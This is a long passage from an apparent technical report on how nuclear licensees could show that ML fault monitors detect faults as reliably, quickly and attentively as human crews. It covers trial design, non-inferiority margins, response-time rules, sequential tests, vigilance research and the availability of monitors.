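None of these sources is likely to be enough for slow faults in normal operation, such as a worn bearing, so the licensee will probably have to run its own trial. Engineers could add the signs of known faults to recorded pump data and replay it on the crew's usual displays while the crew does its usual amount of other work. The model would receive the same data. To test field rounds, they could place harmless imitations of faults around the plant, such as a false reading on a gauge or coloured water under a pipe. An independent team would keep the list of faults secret from the crew and the model's developers.

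The team should record people's false alarms as well as their misses. An operator who investigates an odd noise and finds nothing may not write it down, so plant records can make people's false alarm rate look close to zero.

This kind of trial can be biased in either direction. If it packs several years' worth of faults into a month, people will expect faults and look harder for them, so the human baseline will probably be too high. That makes the test stricter for the model, which is the safer error. If the developers trained the model on faults from the same simulation, the test is biased in the model's favor.

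### How much worse still counts as "as good"

No trial can prove that two detection rates are exactly equal. The licensee therefore needs a non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall against the human baseline that still counts as "at least as good". If people detect a share H of faults, the model detects a share M, and the margin is δ, the claim is that M is greater than H − δ. The trial supports the claim only if the whole plausible range for M − H lies above −δ.

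Suppose a trial has 200 faults. The crew and the model both catch 160, the crew alone catches 16, the model alone catches 14, and both miss 10. The crew has detected 88% and the model 87%, a shortfall of one percentage point. But the two disagreed on 30 faults, and chance could easily have split those 30 differently. A standard calculation shows that, at 95% confidence, the model could be as much as 5.5 points worse, so it fails if the margin is two points. A larger trial might have shown that the true shortfall was within the margin.

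A supplier might instead report "no significant difference" between its model and the crew, but a trial with only ten faults would almost always give that result, because it could detect only a very large difference.

The margin should be based on the risk. The number of extra faults missed each year is the number of relevant faults a year multiplied by the drop in detection rate. For example, if there are 0.1 relevant faults a year, a detection rate two percentage points lower adds 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 missed faults a year, or one every 500 years. If other protection fails to stop one missed fault in a hundred, the added frequency of harm is 0.00002 a year. For a fault that occurs ten times a year, the same drop in detection rate would add one missed fault every five years.

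The licensee can also work backwards from the number of extra missed faults it can justify. If that is at most 0.0005 a year, and there are 0.1 faults a year, the margin is 0.0005 ÷ 0.1, or half a percentage point. It should check the margin against the human miss rate as well. If people miss 1.3% of faults, as in the SACADA example, a two-point margin would allow a model to miss 3.3%, about two and a half times as many.

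Losses within the margin can also add up over time. If the licensee compares each upgrade with the version before it, three upgrades could each lose two points and still pass. To prevent this, the licensee should keep comparing new versions with the original human baseline, even after the people who set it have stopped doing the job.

One way to put Adelard's "probably better" into numbers is to require the model to stay within the margin on every measure and to do better than the people on at least one that matters for safety. For that measure, the whole plausible range for the difference would have to lie above zero.

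### Separate pass marks for detection, speed and false alarms

A single overall score, which a supplier may prefer, can let good performance on one measure hide a failure on another. For example, lowering the alert threshold might raise detection from 88% to 93% but also raise false alarms from two a month to two a day. A score weighted mostly toward detection would improve, even though the crew might soon stop investigating the alerts.

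Average detection time can also mislead, because it leaves out leaks that were never found. Suppose a crew finds ten leaks, nine of them after one hour each and the last after 21 hours, for an average of three hours. A monitor finds the first nine after two hours each and never finds the tenth. Its average of two hours makes it look faster than the crew, although it took twice as long to find each of the nine leaks and missed the hardest one.

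The licensee can avoid this by counting a detection only if it comes early enough for someone to act. The deadline depends on how quickly the fault develops and how long the response takes. A report of a worn bearing may still be useful after a week, while a report of a large coolant leak may be useless after an hour. The licensee can then set a separate pass mark for delay, such as the time by which the monitor must have reported 90% of all faults, counting missed faults in the total.

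The false alarm limit should depend on how much time the crew can spare. If each alert takes 20 minutes to investigate, two a day would take up 40 minutes of the crew's time, leaving less time to look for other faults. The limit should cover all the monitors in the room together, since ten models that each raise a tolerable number of false alarms could together raise too many.

A risk model could combine all three measures by estimating how much harm each miss, delay and false alarm would cause. That may be useful for an ALARP argument, but the weights would be uncertain, and a supplier could adjust them until its product came out ahead. A separate pass mark for each measure is cruder but harder to manipulate.

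### Whether people are the right standard

A model can match people on average and still do worse on the most serious faults. Suppose a test includes 90 worn bearings and 10 coolant leaks. A crew finds 72 of the bearings and all 10 leaks, or 82% overall, while the model finds 81 bearings and 6 leaks, or 87%. Few engineers would accept four missed leaks in return for finding nine more bearings. In principle, the solution is to set a separate pass mark for each class of fault and to let the model do little or no worse than the crew on the gravest. But the gravest faults are also the rarest, so the licensee will probably have to test the model on simulated ones.

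A trial can include only the faults that its designers thought of, but a field operator may notice something that nobody listed, such as a smell of hot insulation. The licensee can search old reports for such discoveries and check how many the model could have made. If it could not have made some of them, the licensee needs to keep the operators' rounds or find another way to detect such faults, however well the model does on the listed ones.

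Matching people is also a low standard if they have poor equipment. By SPAR-H's multipliers, a bad interface alone would raise an operator's error probability from 1% to 10%. A model that missed 5% would beat that operator, but a better display might reduce the operator's misses to 1% without ML. The licensee would also have to rule out that simpler remedy.

Others may object that the comparison is too strict. Plants have relied on field operators for decades without measuring their detection rates, so it may seem unfair to require a model to pass a test that the operators never had to pass. Measuring the operators may also be slow and expensive, which would delay a useful monitor.

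The objection is only partly right about the facts. Instructors do assess control-room crews in simulators, and SACADA consists of the results, but they mostly assess how crews respond to emergencies. There is far less evidence about monitoring during quiet periods and field rounds, the jobs developers most want to automate.

In its 2021 report for ONR, Adelard observed that ML systems will be uncertain in their performance, "just as people are", and will need benchmarks and measures of that uncertainty. A model can be riskier than people who have the same miss rate, because copies of the model share the same blind spots. This is a good reason to test the model more thoroughly than the people were tested. The reason is much weaker if the model only adds to existing checks, and the licensee could start using such a model while it is still measuring how well people perform.

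A licensee can instead set an absolute target, which avoids the difficulty of measuring people. If a plant's operators expect 0.1 faults a year and can tolerate missing 0.001, the monitor has to detect 99% of faults. But a model can meet an absolute target and still be worse than the crew it replaces, as could happen with the 90% target for weld radiographs. If the crew detects 99.8% of faults, a model that detects 99% would miss five times as many. Matching the crew is not always enough either, because a crew that detects only 95% misses five times as many faults as the plant can tolerate. A licensee that proposes to replace people should therefore require the model to both match the crew and meet the target. If the crew falls short of the target, the licensee should fix that whether or not it buys the model.

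## Whether the machine responds sooner

Faster response is the first benefit on Adelard's list. After a fault is detected, someone has to work out what is wrong (diagnosis), choose what to do (decision) and do it (action). Faster response looks like the easiest benefit to prove because software can check every sensor on a pump each second, while a field operator passes the pump once every few hours, but this comparison covers only detection, the first part of the response.

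This table uses invented times for a slow coolant leak at a pump. The field operator makes a round every four hours, so a leak that starts at a random moment begins, on average, two hours before the next round.

| Part of the response | Field operator on rounds | ML monitor |
|---|---|---|
| **Detection** | 120 minutes | 20 minutes |
| **Diagnosis** | 5 minutes | 25 minutes |
| **Decision** | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
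| **Action** | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| **Total** | 165 minutes | 85 minutes |

The monitor detects the leak six times as fast, but the whole response is only about twice as fast because diagnosis takes longer than before. An operator who finds a puddle already knows where the leak is, while an alert may show only that some readings are inconsistent, so somebody then has to go and find the leak.

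In the control room, the monitor must also respond sooner than an ordinary fixed-limit alarm. It can do this if several readings change together before any one of them reaches its limit. *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* (2025) describes a monitor of this kind and reports a trial on four radiation detectors at PUR-1, a small research reactor, whereas a modern reactor could supply up to 2,000 signals.

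### The 30-minute expectation

ONR does not want safety cases to rely on people to respond within the first half hour or so. Under its principle ESS.8, safety systems should start automatically and need no human help for fast-acting faults, typically those that leave less than 30 minutes to respond. An ML monitor that only alerts the crew can't replace such a system, however quickly it works.

The 30 minutes is a rule for designers. According to ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors, it does not come from an analysis of how long operators take. People are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when many alarms are sounding and they do not yet understand the situation, so the equipment should be able to handle the fault without their help during that time.

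The guide's 30 minutes start when the plant shows the operator that a safety system is needed, which may be some time after the need arises. A faster monitor could shorten that delay. If the delay fell from ten minutes to two, the licensee could count on manual action from 32 minutes after the need arose instead of 40. The deadline for the action would stay the same, because it depends on how the fault develops.

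This may soon change. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, merges ESS.8 and ESS.9 into one principle, EDS.11, in which the approximately 30 minutes run "from the fault". Read literally, the new wording would give the crew in this example 28 of the 30 minutes instead of 20, but the licensee could not rely on manual action any earlier. The consultation closed on 18 September, and ONR (2026) aims to publish the final principles in December.

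In its 2021 report for ONR, Adelard asked whether the 30-minute assumption would still be reasonable for a system with ML, and left the question open. A model that gives a correct diagnosis might help the crew understand a fault sooner. But a crew that has left the monitoring to a model may need extra time to catch up. Under the draft principles, designers should allow for this extra time when people have to take over from failed automation.

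The guide permits exceptions. A crane driver may get credit for stopping the crane in less than 30 minutes, because the driver is already in control, the possible faults are few and clear, and the right action is always to stop. An alert that a pump is behaving unusually meets few of those conditions. If the control room has to send someone to the equipment, the licensee should normally allow at least 30 minutes for detection and diagnosis, plus time for communication, travel and the work.

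### Time available and time required

For people to respond soon enough, the time available has to exceed the time required by enough to cover the uncertainty in both. Engineers model the fault to estimate the time available, which ends at the last moment when the action would still work. The time required is how long people take to respond, which analysts estimate from task analysis, simulators or observation.

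American regulators took up this problem in 1978, when plants relied on operators to respond to certain disturbances. After a loss of coolant, for example, operators at some plants had to switch the emergency cooling to a new water source by hand, and the size of the broken pipe determined how long they had to do it. The NRC's *Item B-17* records the effort to set a time criterion and decide which actions to automate.

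*A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) gives the minimum times from the 1994 edition of the industry standard ANSI/ANS-58.8. Those times came from simulator measurements. The table applies them to an action that takes a single manipulation, such as turning one switch.

| How often the event is expected | Diagnosis | Action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
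| At least once in 10 years | 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 minutes | 4 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Once in 100 to a million years | 20 minutes | 6 minutes | 26 minutes |

Lee and colleagues, who work for a Korean plant designer, argue that assuming a flat 30-minute delay before operators act is too cautious for the more common events. They cite a break in the pipe that carries coolant out of the reactor system for cleaning. Korean safety analyses assumed no operator action for 30 minutes, while the NRC had let analyses count on operator action after ten minutes at the American plant on which the Korean design was based.

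The 1994 edition is out of date. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers methods for calculating and validating time limits, so a licensee should not just copy the older figures. The NRC has separate guidance for manual actions during a fire, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (Kolaczkowski, 2007). As its title suggests, one successful trial isn't enough. A crew that finishes with ten seconds to spare has shown that the action is feasible but not that it is reliable, because a slightly slower crew would fail.

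#### How long crews take

Jung (2024), in *Investigation of Human Performance in Diagnosing Unexpected Events at Nuclear Power Plants*, timed 12 crews as they handled five kinds of emergency in a full-scope simulator of a Korean plant, which produced 105 records. After the reactor tripped, each crew checked the plant's safety functions and then followed a flowchart to identify the event. On average, this took from 5.3 minutes for a total loss of feedwater to 10.4 minutes for an excessive steam demand combined with a failed safety system.

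The crews made 15 errors, 11 of them wrong diagnoses and four late ones. All 15 occurred in the three kinds of event that included more complex scenarios. Instructors stepped in when a crew ran out of time, so the averages may understate how long the slowest crews would have needed.

Jung measured these times from a reactor trip, which nobody in a control room can miss, so they cover diagnosis but not detection. A monitor that raised an earlier alert without explaining it would not shorten them. They also don't measure how long a worn bearing goes unnoticed between rounds, which a licensee would need to know to claim that a model detects it sooner.

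#### What extra minutes are worth

Analysts sometimes estimate the chance that a crew will respond too late from the time it has. The formula in Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* is

P = 1 − Φ[ln(T ÷ T½) ÷ σ]

where T is the time the crew has to work out its response, after subtracting the time needed to carry it out. T½ is the time within which half of crews respond, σ describes how much crews vary, and Φ is the standard normal distribution. With invented values of ten minutes for T½ and 0.5 for σ, the results are:

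| Time to work out a response | Chance that the crew is too late |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 21% |
| 25 minutes | 3.3% |
| 60 minutes | 0.02% |
| 70 minutes | 0.005% |

An alert that comes ten minutes earlier helps a crew a great deal if it would otherwise have 15 minutes to act, but hardly at all if it would have an hour. A licensee that claims faster alerts improve safety therefore has to say how much time the crew has now.

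The formula covers only failures caused by slowness. A crew that has settled on the wrong diagnosis may not correct it even with another ten minutes, and most of the errors in Jung's study were wrong diagnoses. ONR also reminds inspectors that the interface, procedures and training may matter more than time.

### Why a monitor is not instantaneous

A model can process a reading in a fraction of a second, but it has to wait for the reading, and one reading is rarely enough to separate a fault from noise.

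The first delay is the sampling interval. *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series* (2026) uses data from the cooling-water intakes at Blayais, a four-reactor French plant where leaves carried by the rivers can clog the filters and cause an automatic shutdown. The data has one reading per hour from 1996 to 2021. If the intake began to clog just after a reading, a detector would receive no data about it for almost an hour, however good its model was.

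Many monitors then average several readings to smooth out noise. Suppose a bearing suddenly becomes 10°C hotter, and the software takes one reading a minute and raises an alert when the average of the last ten is 6°C above normal. It will need six hot readings to raise the alert.

A persistence rule adds more delay. If the average has to stay above the limit for three readings in a row, the alert comes after eight minutes, while an alarm on the raw temperature could have sounded within one minute.

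These rules exist to reduce false alarms. At a 1% false alarm rate and one reading a minute, if the noise in each reading is independent, waiting for three readings in a row above the alarm threshold would cut false alarms from about 14 a day to about one every two years.

### The sequential probability ratio test

Averages and persistence rules make the software wait for a set number of readings even when the evidence is already strong. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Engineers use it to monitor sensors.

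For each reading, the software calculates how likely that reading would be with a fault and without one, and adds the logarithm of the ratio to a running score. If the score reaches an upper limit, the software raises an alert. If it reaches a lower limit, the software treats the equipment as healthy, resets the score to zero and starts a new test.

Let x be the gap between a reading and the model's estimate, and let m be the shift that the engineers want to catch, both measured in standard deviations of the normal noise. Each reading adds m × (x − m/2) to the score. For a shift of one standard deviation, this is x − 0.5. Readings of 1.4, 0.3 and 1.8 therefore add 0.9, −0.2 and 1.3, for a total of 2.0.

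The limits depend on the error rates the engineers will accept. If α is the chance of a false alarm and β the chance of a miss in one test, the upper limit is ln((1 − β)/α) and the lower limit is ln(β/(1 − α)). With α at 0.001 and β at 0.01, the limits are about 6.9 and −4.6.

When the bearing has shifted by one standard deviation, an average reading adds 0.5 to the score, so the test needs about 14 readings to reach a result. For a shift half as large, the engineers would set m to 0.5. An average reading would then add only 0.125, and the test would need about 54 readings. At one reading a minute, the two tests would take about 14 and 54 minutes. These are averages for a fault that is present from the start of the test. A fault that begins partway through usually takes a little longer to detect, because healthy readings have already lowered the score.

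A test with the same error rates but a fixed number of readings would need 30 for the larger shift, so the sequential test saves about half the time, but it still has a trade-off between speed and false alarms. The 0.001 false-alarm probability applies to each test, and on healthy equipment a test for the larger shift lasts only about nine readings. At one reading a minute, the software completes about 157 tests a day, so a single signal produces a false alarm about every six days. A plant has many signals, and their false alarms add up. Cutting false alarms to a tenth would lengthen the average detection time from 14 minutes to 18 for the larger shift, and from 54 to 72 for the smaller one.

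The engineers also have to choose m before they know how large the fault will be. If they set the test for a shift of one standard deviation and the real shift is half that, detection takes about 79 minutes on average, including the tests that wrongly end in "healthy". The choice is even harder for a worn bearing, because its temperature may rise gradually over weeks instead of jumping.

Taking readings more often helps less than the calculation suggests. The calculation assumes that the noise in each reading is independent, but two temperatures taken a second apart usually share most of their noise. Taking sixty readings a minute would therefore not produce an alert in 14 seconds, and software that treated the readings as independent would raise many more false alarms. A supplier's claim that its monitor "detects faults in 14 minutes" means little unless the supplier also states the size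 of the shift, the false alarm rate and the kind of noise in the test.

### Delays in tests of ML detectors

The most detailed delay figures come from electricity grids, where a protective device has to disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second. *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (2026) compares detectors that make a decision every 2.5 milliseconds. It found that 95% of delays were at most 2.43 and 3.00 milliseconds for the two best detectors, and at most 14.03 and 20.68 milliseconds for two others.

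All of these detectors responded faster than a person could. The slowest one responded early to the unbalanced faults it caught, but it missed 38.3% of the stretches of signal in which a fault had fully developed, which is a more serious problem than its delay. The usual summary score can hide large differences in how often detectors miss faults. Two detectors had scores that differed by only 0.0007, yet one missed developed faults about 280 times as often as the other.

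Some detectors also withdrew an alert while the fault was still present. The two best did this in 0.31% and 0.17% of cases, and the others in 11.1% and 16.8%. On a grid, the device may already have acted by then. In a control room, an operator who looked up a minute later might see a normal display. A test should therefore record whether the alert lasts as well as when it begins. Under ONR's draft principles, alarms linked to safety system actions should not reset themselves.

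Delays are harder to measure on real equipment, because engineers may not know when a fault began. *Enhancing failure prediction in nuclear industry* (2025) uses 20 sensors and a fault log from a piece of nuclear equipment. The log changes from 0 to 1 when the automation registers a fault and takes the equipment offline. An alert two days before that change is two days ahead of the existing automation, but it may be weeks after the wear began and later than a technician would have noticed an odd noise.

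The Blayais data has the same limitation. It marks 20 events that caused a shutdown, grouped into only six periods. With it, evaluators can measure how long before a shutdown a detector raised an alert. To show that the detector is faster than the crew, they would also need to know when the crew first noticed the problem developing.

All of these tests measured software without comparing its speed with a crew's. The licensee would have to time people and the model on the same faults, starting when each fault begins. It could do this by replaying recorded data with faults added at known times. A supplier's detection time is not comparable with the five to ten minutes in Jung's simulator study, because the supplier stops timing at the alert and nearly all of the time Jung measured came after that point.

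### When an earlier alert makes the plant safer

An earlier alert is most valuable for faults that take from about half an hour to a few days to become serious. A clogging water intake could be one of them, if the crew can clean the filters or reduce power before the reactor shuts down. In a fast accident, the automatic protection system will act before anyone can read an alert, so a few seconds' warning to the crew gains very little. For a slow fault, such as a worn bearing that will last another two months, a day's delay hardly matters.

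Earlier detection helps only if someone uses the extra time to respond. Suppose a monitor detects a leak at 2 a.m. and alerts an engineer who starts work at 8 a.m. Under the old arrangement, a field operator would have found the leak on the 4 a.m. round and closed a valve. The plant now responds four hours later than it would have, even though the monitor detected the leak two hours sooner. Sending the alert to the control room would solve this if the crew has the authority and staff to act at night and has not learned to discount the monitor's alerts.

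The licensee could instead let the monitor act by itself, for example by switching to a standby pump. This removes the wait for a person but makes false alarms more disruptive. One false alarm every six days may be tolerable if it only puts a message on a screen. But if each one stops a healthy pump, the monitor will regularly disturb the plant. The licensee would then need to raise the alert threshold, which would make the monitor slower to respond and lose some of the speed that justified automatic action.

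## Whether the machine keeps attention where people lose it

The second benefit on Adelard's list for ONR is better concentration on repetitive and tedious tasks. An ML monitor whose model is frozen gives the same output for the same data at the start and end of a night shift. People watching for rare events tend to miss more of them as the watch goes on, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. To claim the benefit, a licensee has to show that people lose attention at the specific job, and that the monitor's own interruptions cause fewer missed detections than people's lapses did.

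### Mackworth's clock

The research began with wartime radar. British aircrew flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching a screen for the small marks that meant a German submarine. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but according to *Workload Transition*, a book from the US National Academies, they missed more of the marks as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

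In a test Norman Mackworth published in 1948, observers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock dial, one step every second. About 24 times an hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps, and the observers had to respond. They caught about 85% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 73% in the remaining hour and a half.

Most of the loss came early, so changing the observer every half hour would avoid much of it. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on results reduced or removed the loss in Mackworth's experiments, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a 1958 experiment by H. M. Jenkins, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the loss.

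These remedies are cheap, and they affect the human performance that a licensee has to compare the machine with. An automated monitor that outperforms one person watching alone for two hours may not outperform two people who relieve each other every half hour.

### Why detection falls

One explanation for why people lose attention is that watching uses up mental resources faster than they can restore them. Helton and Russell (2015) explain that the theory concerns the resources that control attention, not willpower in general. It predicts a steeper decline when the task also relies on memory. An operator who has to remember what a gauge read an hour ago should therefore tire sooner than one who can see the last hour on a graph.

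The opposite explanation, underload, is that the task is so dull that attention drifts. Grier (2003) argues against this, citing evidence that people find such tasks demanding and stressful, and report more fatigue, restlessness and headaches as a watch goes on. But a task can be both dull and tiring, and Klein and Feltmate conclude that several causes operate together, in proportions that vary with the situation. Shift planning depends on the cause, because operators need rest if they are depleted and more to do if they are underloaded.

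Researchers also disagree about what happens to the observer's judgement. Detections can fall because the observer becomes worse at telling a signal from the background, stops reporting doubtful cases, or isn't looking some of the time.

A 1995 review by See and colleagues covered 138 experimental conditions and found that people's ability to tell signals from background fell by an average of 0.73 standard deviations (median 0.55) between the start and end of a watch. Later critics argued that some of this fall was an artefact. If an observer who starts with 90% detections and 1% false alarms becomes more reluctant to report, detections can drop to 80% but false alarms have almost no room to drop, so the usual calculation shows a loss of ability. In 2021 McCarley and Yamani used a method that separates loss of ability, reluctance to report and lapses of attention, and found evidence of all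 three. When other researchers applied the method to a larger set of data, the apparent loss of ability turned out to be lapses.

A better display might help an observer who can't make out the signal, and a crew that welcomes uncertain reports might help one who is too cautious to report it. Neither does much for an observer who has stopped looking, so lapses of attention are the best argument for an automated monitor.

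### Rare faults

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun showed observers a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report any row in which one disc was slightly larger. The share of such rows ranged from 2% to 36% between groups. Observers in groups with fewer such rows caught a smaller share of them and also raised fewer false alarms, which suggests that these observers had become more cautious about reporting.

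This caution may be a reasonable response to experience. The psychologist A. Craig found in 1978, from 30 published studies, that observers tend to overestimate at first how often the signal will appear. As they learn the true rate, they report fewer signals to match it. Some of the decline during a watch may therefore come from learning rather than fatigue, in which case rest alone would not cure it.

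Real faults in a plant are far rarer than the signals in these experiments. Suppose a field operator reads 100 gauges on each of six rounds a day, and one reading a year reveals a real fault. That is one reading in 219,000, whereas Baddeley and Colquhoun's rarest signal was one in 50. Nobody can safely extend their results that far, but the results support the warning against packing a trial with faults. They also suggest a remedy that doesn't need ML, which is to add harmless imitation faults to ordinary rounds and tell operators afterwards which ones they missed.

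A frozen model scores every reading by the same rule, so its detection does not get worse when faults are rare. But people choose its alert threshold, and if they raise it in response to years of false alarms, the monitor will miss more faults for much the same reason as the observers did.

### Tests in simulated control rooms

The most relevant nuclear experiments compare three tasks that control-room operators do. Checking means looking once at an instrument to confirm its state, detection means watching one instrument continuously for changes, and the third task is operating a control, such as opening a valve. In *Detection Tasks In Nuclear Power Plant Operation* (Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and Mercado, 2016), participants did all three in a simulated emergency. They found detection the most demanding and distressing, and their performance at it fell within periods of only five minutes.

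The NRC has paid for a larger programme at the Human Performance Test Facility. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 1*, Hughes, D’Agostino and colleagues (2023) trained 152 students to play a reactor operator. Half of the experiment used a desktop screen and half used a large touchscreen. In the detection task, each student watched a gauge for five minutes while its level changed 60 times, and had to press a button at every change. They did this for four gauges in a row.

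| Result | Desktop | Touchscreen |
|---|---|---|
| **Changes missed** | 27.5% | 43.0% |
| **Changes correctly reported** | 64.8% | 47.9% |

The difference in misses is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for this kind of study. It is also bigger than the 12-point fall in Mackworth's experiment, so for some jobs changing the display could matter more than eliminating boredom. But not every miss was a lapse of attention. The touchscreen's buttons were hard to press accurately, especially below shoulder height, so some students may have noticed a change but failed to register it.

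Students rated the workload of detection at 38.8 out of 100, checking at 34.3 and operating controls at 34.0. After allowing for other measured factors, the type of task accounted for about 6% of the variation in these ratings. It accounted for about 26% of the variation in blood oxygen at the front of the brain, which rose most during detection. But when students rated their workload during a task instead of afterwards, they rated checking highest, probably because of its quicker pace.

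Hughes and colleagues caution that 60 changes in five minutes were too few to test for a vigilance decrement. That is hard to reconcile with the decline that Reinerman-Jones and colleagues reported within five-minute periods, particularly as all three of them also worked on the later report. The safest reading is that continuous watching is the hardest of the three tasks. These experiments do not establish how fast performance at it declines over a shift.

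#### Students and operators

It is uncertain whether students can stand in for operators. *Novices as Models of Expert Operators* (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 students with 18 former operators on the same simulator and found no significant difference in overall workload. With only 18 operators, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Even if the workload is equal, an experienced operator may catch more with the same effort.

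A second NRC study used 48 former operators in two-person teams, with a researcher as their supervisor. Fifteen of the teams worked through a loss of all AC power in a full-size replica of a control room. The study measured performance by how operators communicated, such as how often they asked for an instruction to be repeated, so it has no miss rate to compare with the students'.

An NRC re-analysis found that students and operators both rated their workload lower than the physical measurements suggested. A crew's report that it is coping well is therefore weak evidence about its attention, and a licensee would do better to measure what the crew detects.

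### From the laboratory to the plant

The signals in Mackworth's test lasted about a second, so an observer who looked away missed them. Many plant faults persist. A leaking pump will still be leaking in ten minutes, and an alarm light stays on until someone deals with it. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over a watch when signals last, as Klein and Feltmate note. When a fault lasts, poorer attention is more likely to delay detection than to prevent it. In a 1958 experiment, people took longer to respond to signals as a 40- to 50-minute watch went on.

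Real crews also have help that a lone observer lacks. Alarms cover many of the readings. Operators talk, answer calls, swap duties and check each other's work, and these interruptions resemble the ones that restored performance in the laboratory. The laboratory task was also very different from monitoring a quiet control room, because the gauge the students had been told to watch changed every five seconds.

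Other differences suggest that laboratory experiments overstate how well operators stay attentive. Most experiments last an hour or two and use volunteers who know that something will happen. A night shift may last 12 hours, with nothing to find, and the operator may have slept badly. Klein and Feltmate report that losing about four hours of sleep has a moderate to large effect on a simple test of reaction time.

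The benefit of automation will therefore vary greatly with the job. It is probably greatest when one person watches alone for brief signals that trigger no alarm, and smallest when a control-room reading already has an alarm. For the ultrasonic record of a reactor lid, the benefit falls somewhere between, because reading the record is long and tedious but the analyst can rest without losing data. A field operator on rounds does not keep a continuous watch, so Mackworth's figures are little help in estimating how many faults that operator misses, even if a supplier quotes them in support of a pump monitor.

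### Skipped and falsified rounds

A more basic failure is that people sometimes don't do the monitoring at all. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room. In 1992 it warned reactor operators about falsified records because staff at several plants had logged rounds they hadn't done or readings they hadn't taken.

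Cases like these prove that the problem exists but not how common it is, because investigators count the false entries they find and nobody similarly counts the honest rounds. A licensee can estimate the rate of false entries at its own plant by comparing the log with electronic records of the doors operators must pass through. This gives a minimum rate, since an operator can enter a room without looking at the gauge.

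If the comparison shows that operators skip 1% of rounds, then at six rounds a day they miss about 22 a year. Each skipped round lengthens the gap between visits from four hours to eight, so a leak that starts at a random time in that gap goes unnoticed for four hours on average instead of two. If the missed rounds cluster on winter nights or in a high-radiation area, the risk is greater than if they were spread evenly.

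Automatic data collection prevents operators from inventing readings, which may be a stronger argument for it than fatigue. This doesn't require a model, though. Skipped visits would be much harder to hide if operators had to scan a tag beside each pump, or if an ordinary sensor recorded the oil level.

### When a monitor stops watching

An automated monitor has lapses too, and they can be hard to notice. If its server stops, the screen may keep showing the last healthy status. If a camera lens gets dirty, the image still arrives, but a small leak no longer stands out.

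A frozen data feed is particularly hard for monitoring software to detect. Suppose the network fails and the software keeps receiving the last temperature, flow and vibration readings from a pump. Those readings were consistent with each other when the feed froze, so they stay consistent, and a model of normal behaviour will calculate a low anomaly score for as long as the failure lasts, whatever happens to the pump. If only the temperature reading freezes, the software is more likely to detect the failure, because the other readings will change and the mismatch will raise the score.

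| What fails | What the crew may see | What can reveal the failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Server** | The last healthy status | A missing heartbeat signal |
| **Whole data feed** | Steady, normal readings | Old timestamps |
| **One sensor** | A plausible reading | Disagreement with related sensors |
| **Camera lens** | A slightly dull picture | A blurred test pattern |
| **Link to the control room** | No alerts | A test alert that never arrives |

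An exhausted field operator affects one set of rounds, and a colleague may notice. But one server may monitor every pump in the plant, so if it fails, automated monitoring stops for all of them. A model that isn't updated can also start missing problems it used to detect, even while the system is running, if the plant's data gradually changes.

#### Heartbeat signals

A heartbeat is a short message that the monitor sends at a regular interval, such as every ten seconds, to show that it is running. A separate timer sounds an alarm if several messages in a row fail to arrive. The timer should be simple and have its own power supply, so that it does not fail along with the monitor.

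If a small background program sends the heartbeat message, it can keep sending it after the model has crashed. A better design sends the message only after the software has received a new reading, calculated a score and passed the result on. Each reading also needs a timestamp added at the instrument end, because one added on arrival would make an old value look new.

Engineers can check for frozen sensors by looking for readings that stay exactly the same for too long, since real measurements nearly always contain some noise. But many plant data systems save space by recording a value only when it has changed by a set amount. A working sensor may then look frozen when the temperature is steady, and the check will produce false alarms unless it allows for this.

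#### Test inputs

To check that the monitor would detect a fault, which a heartbeat cannot show, engineers feed in a known fault and see whether an alert comes out. Every night, they might replay ten minutes of data from a worn bearing. This tests the model, the threshold and the route to the control room, but not the sensor. To include the sensor in the test, someone has to warm or shake it, or place a test object in front of the camera. Between these tests, software can check the sharpness of the image using a printed pattern that is always in view.

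Test alerts need a clear label at the end of the chain, so that nobody sends a field operator to a healthy pump or dismisses a real alert as a test. The monitor also has to keep processing live data during the test. Test faults should be close to the smallest the safety case expects the monitor to detect, because a monitor can pass an easy test and still miss smaller faults. For example, a lens dirty enough to hide a small drip may still allow the software to recognise a large puddle.

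### What 99.5% availability means

Availability is the share of time a system is working. A year has 8,760 hours, so a monitor with 99.5% availability leaves about 44 of them unwatched. Even reliable components can combine to produce this figure. If a sensor, network, server, model and alert display are each available 99.9% of the time and fail at separate times, all five work together only 99.5% of the time.

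The calculation depends on how long failures last:

availability = working time ÷ (working time + down time)

Suppose a monitor runs for an average of 1,000 hours between failures and takes five hours to repair. If someone notices each failure at once, its availability is 1,000 ÷ 1,005, or 99.5%, which leaves about 44 hours a year unwatched. If the failures are silent and an engineer tests the monitor once a week, each failure goes unnoticed for an average of 84 hours. That raises the down time per failure to 89 hours and lowers the availability to 91.8%, which leaves more than 700 hours a year unwatched. With an automatic test every hour, the same equipment would be available about 99.45% of the time. Suppliers sometimes also leave planned maintenance out of the availability figure, and two hours of updates a week would add 104 hours a year to the original 44.

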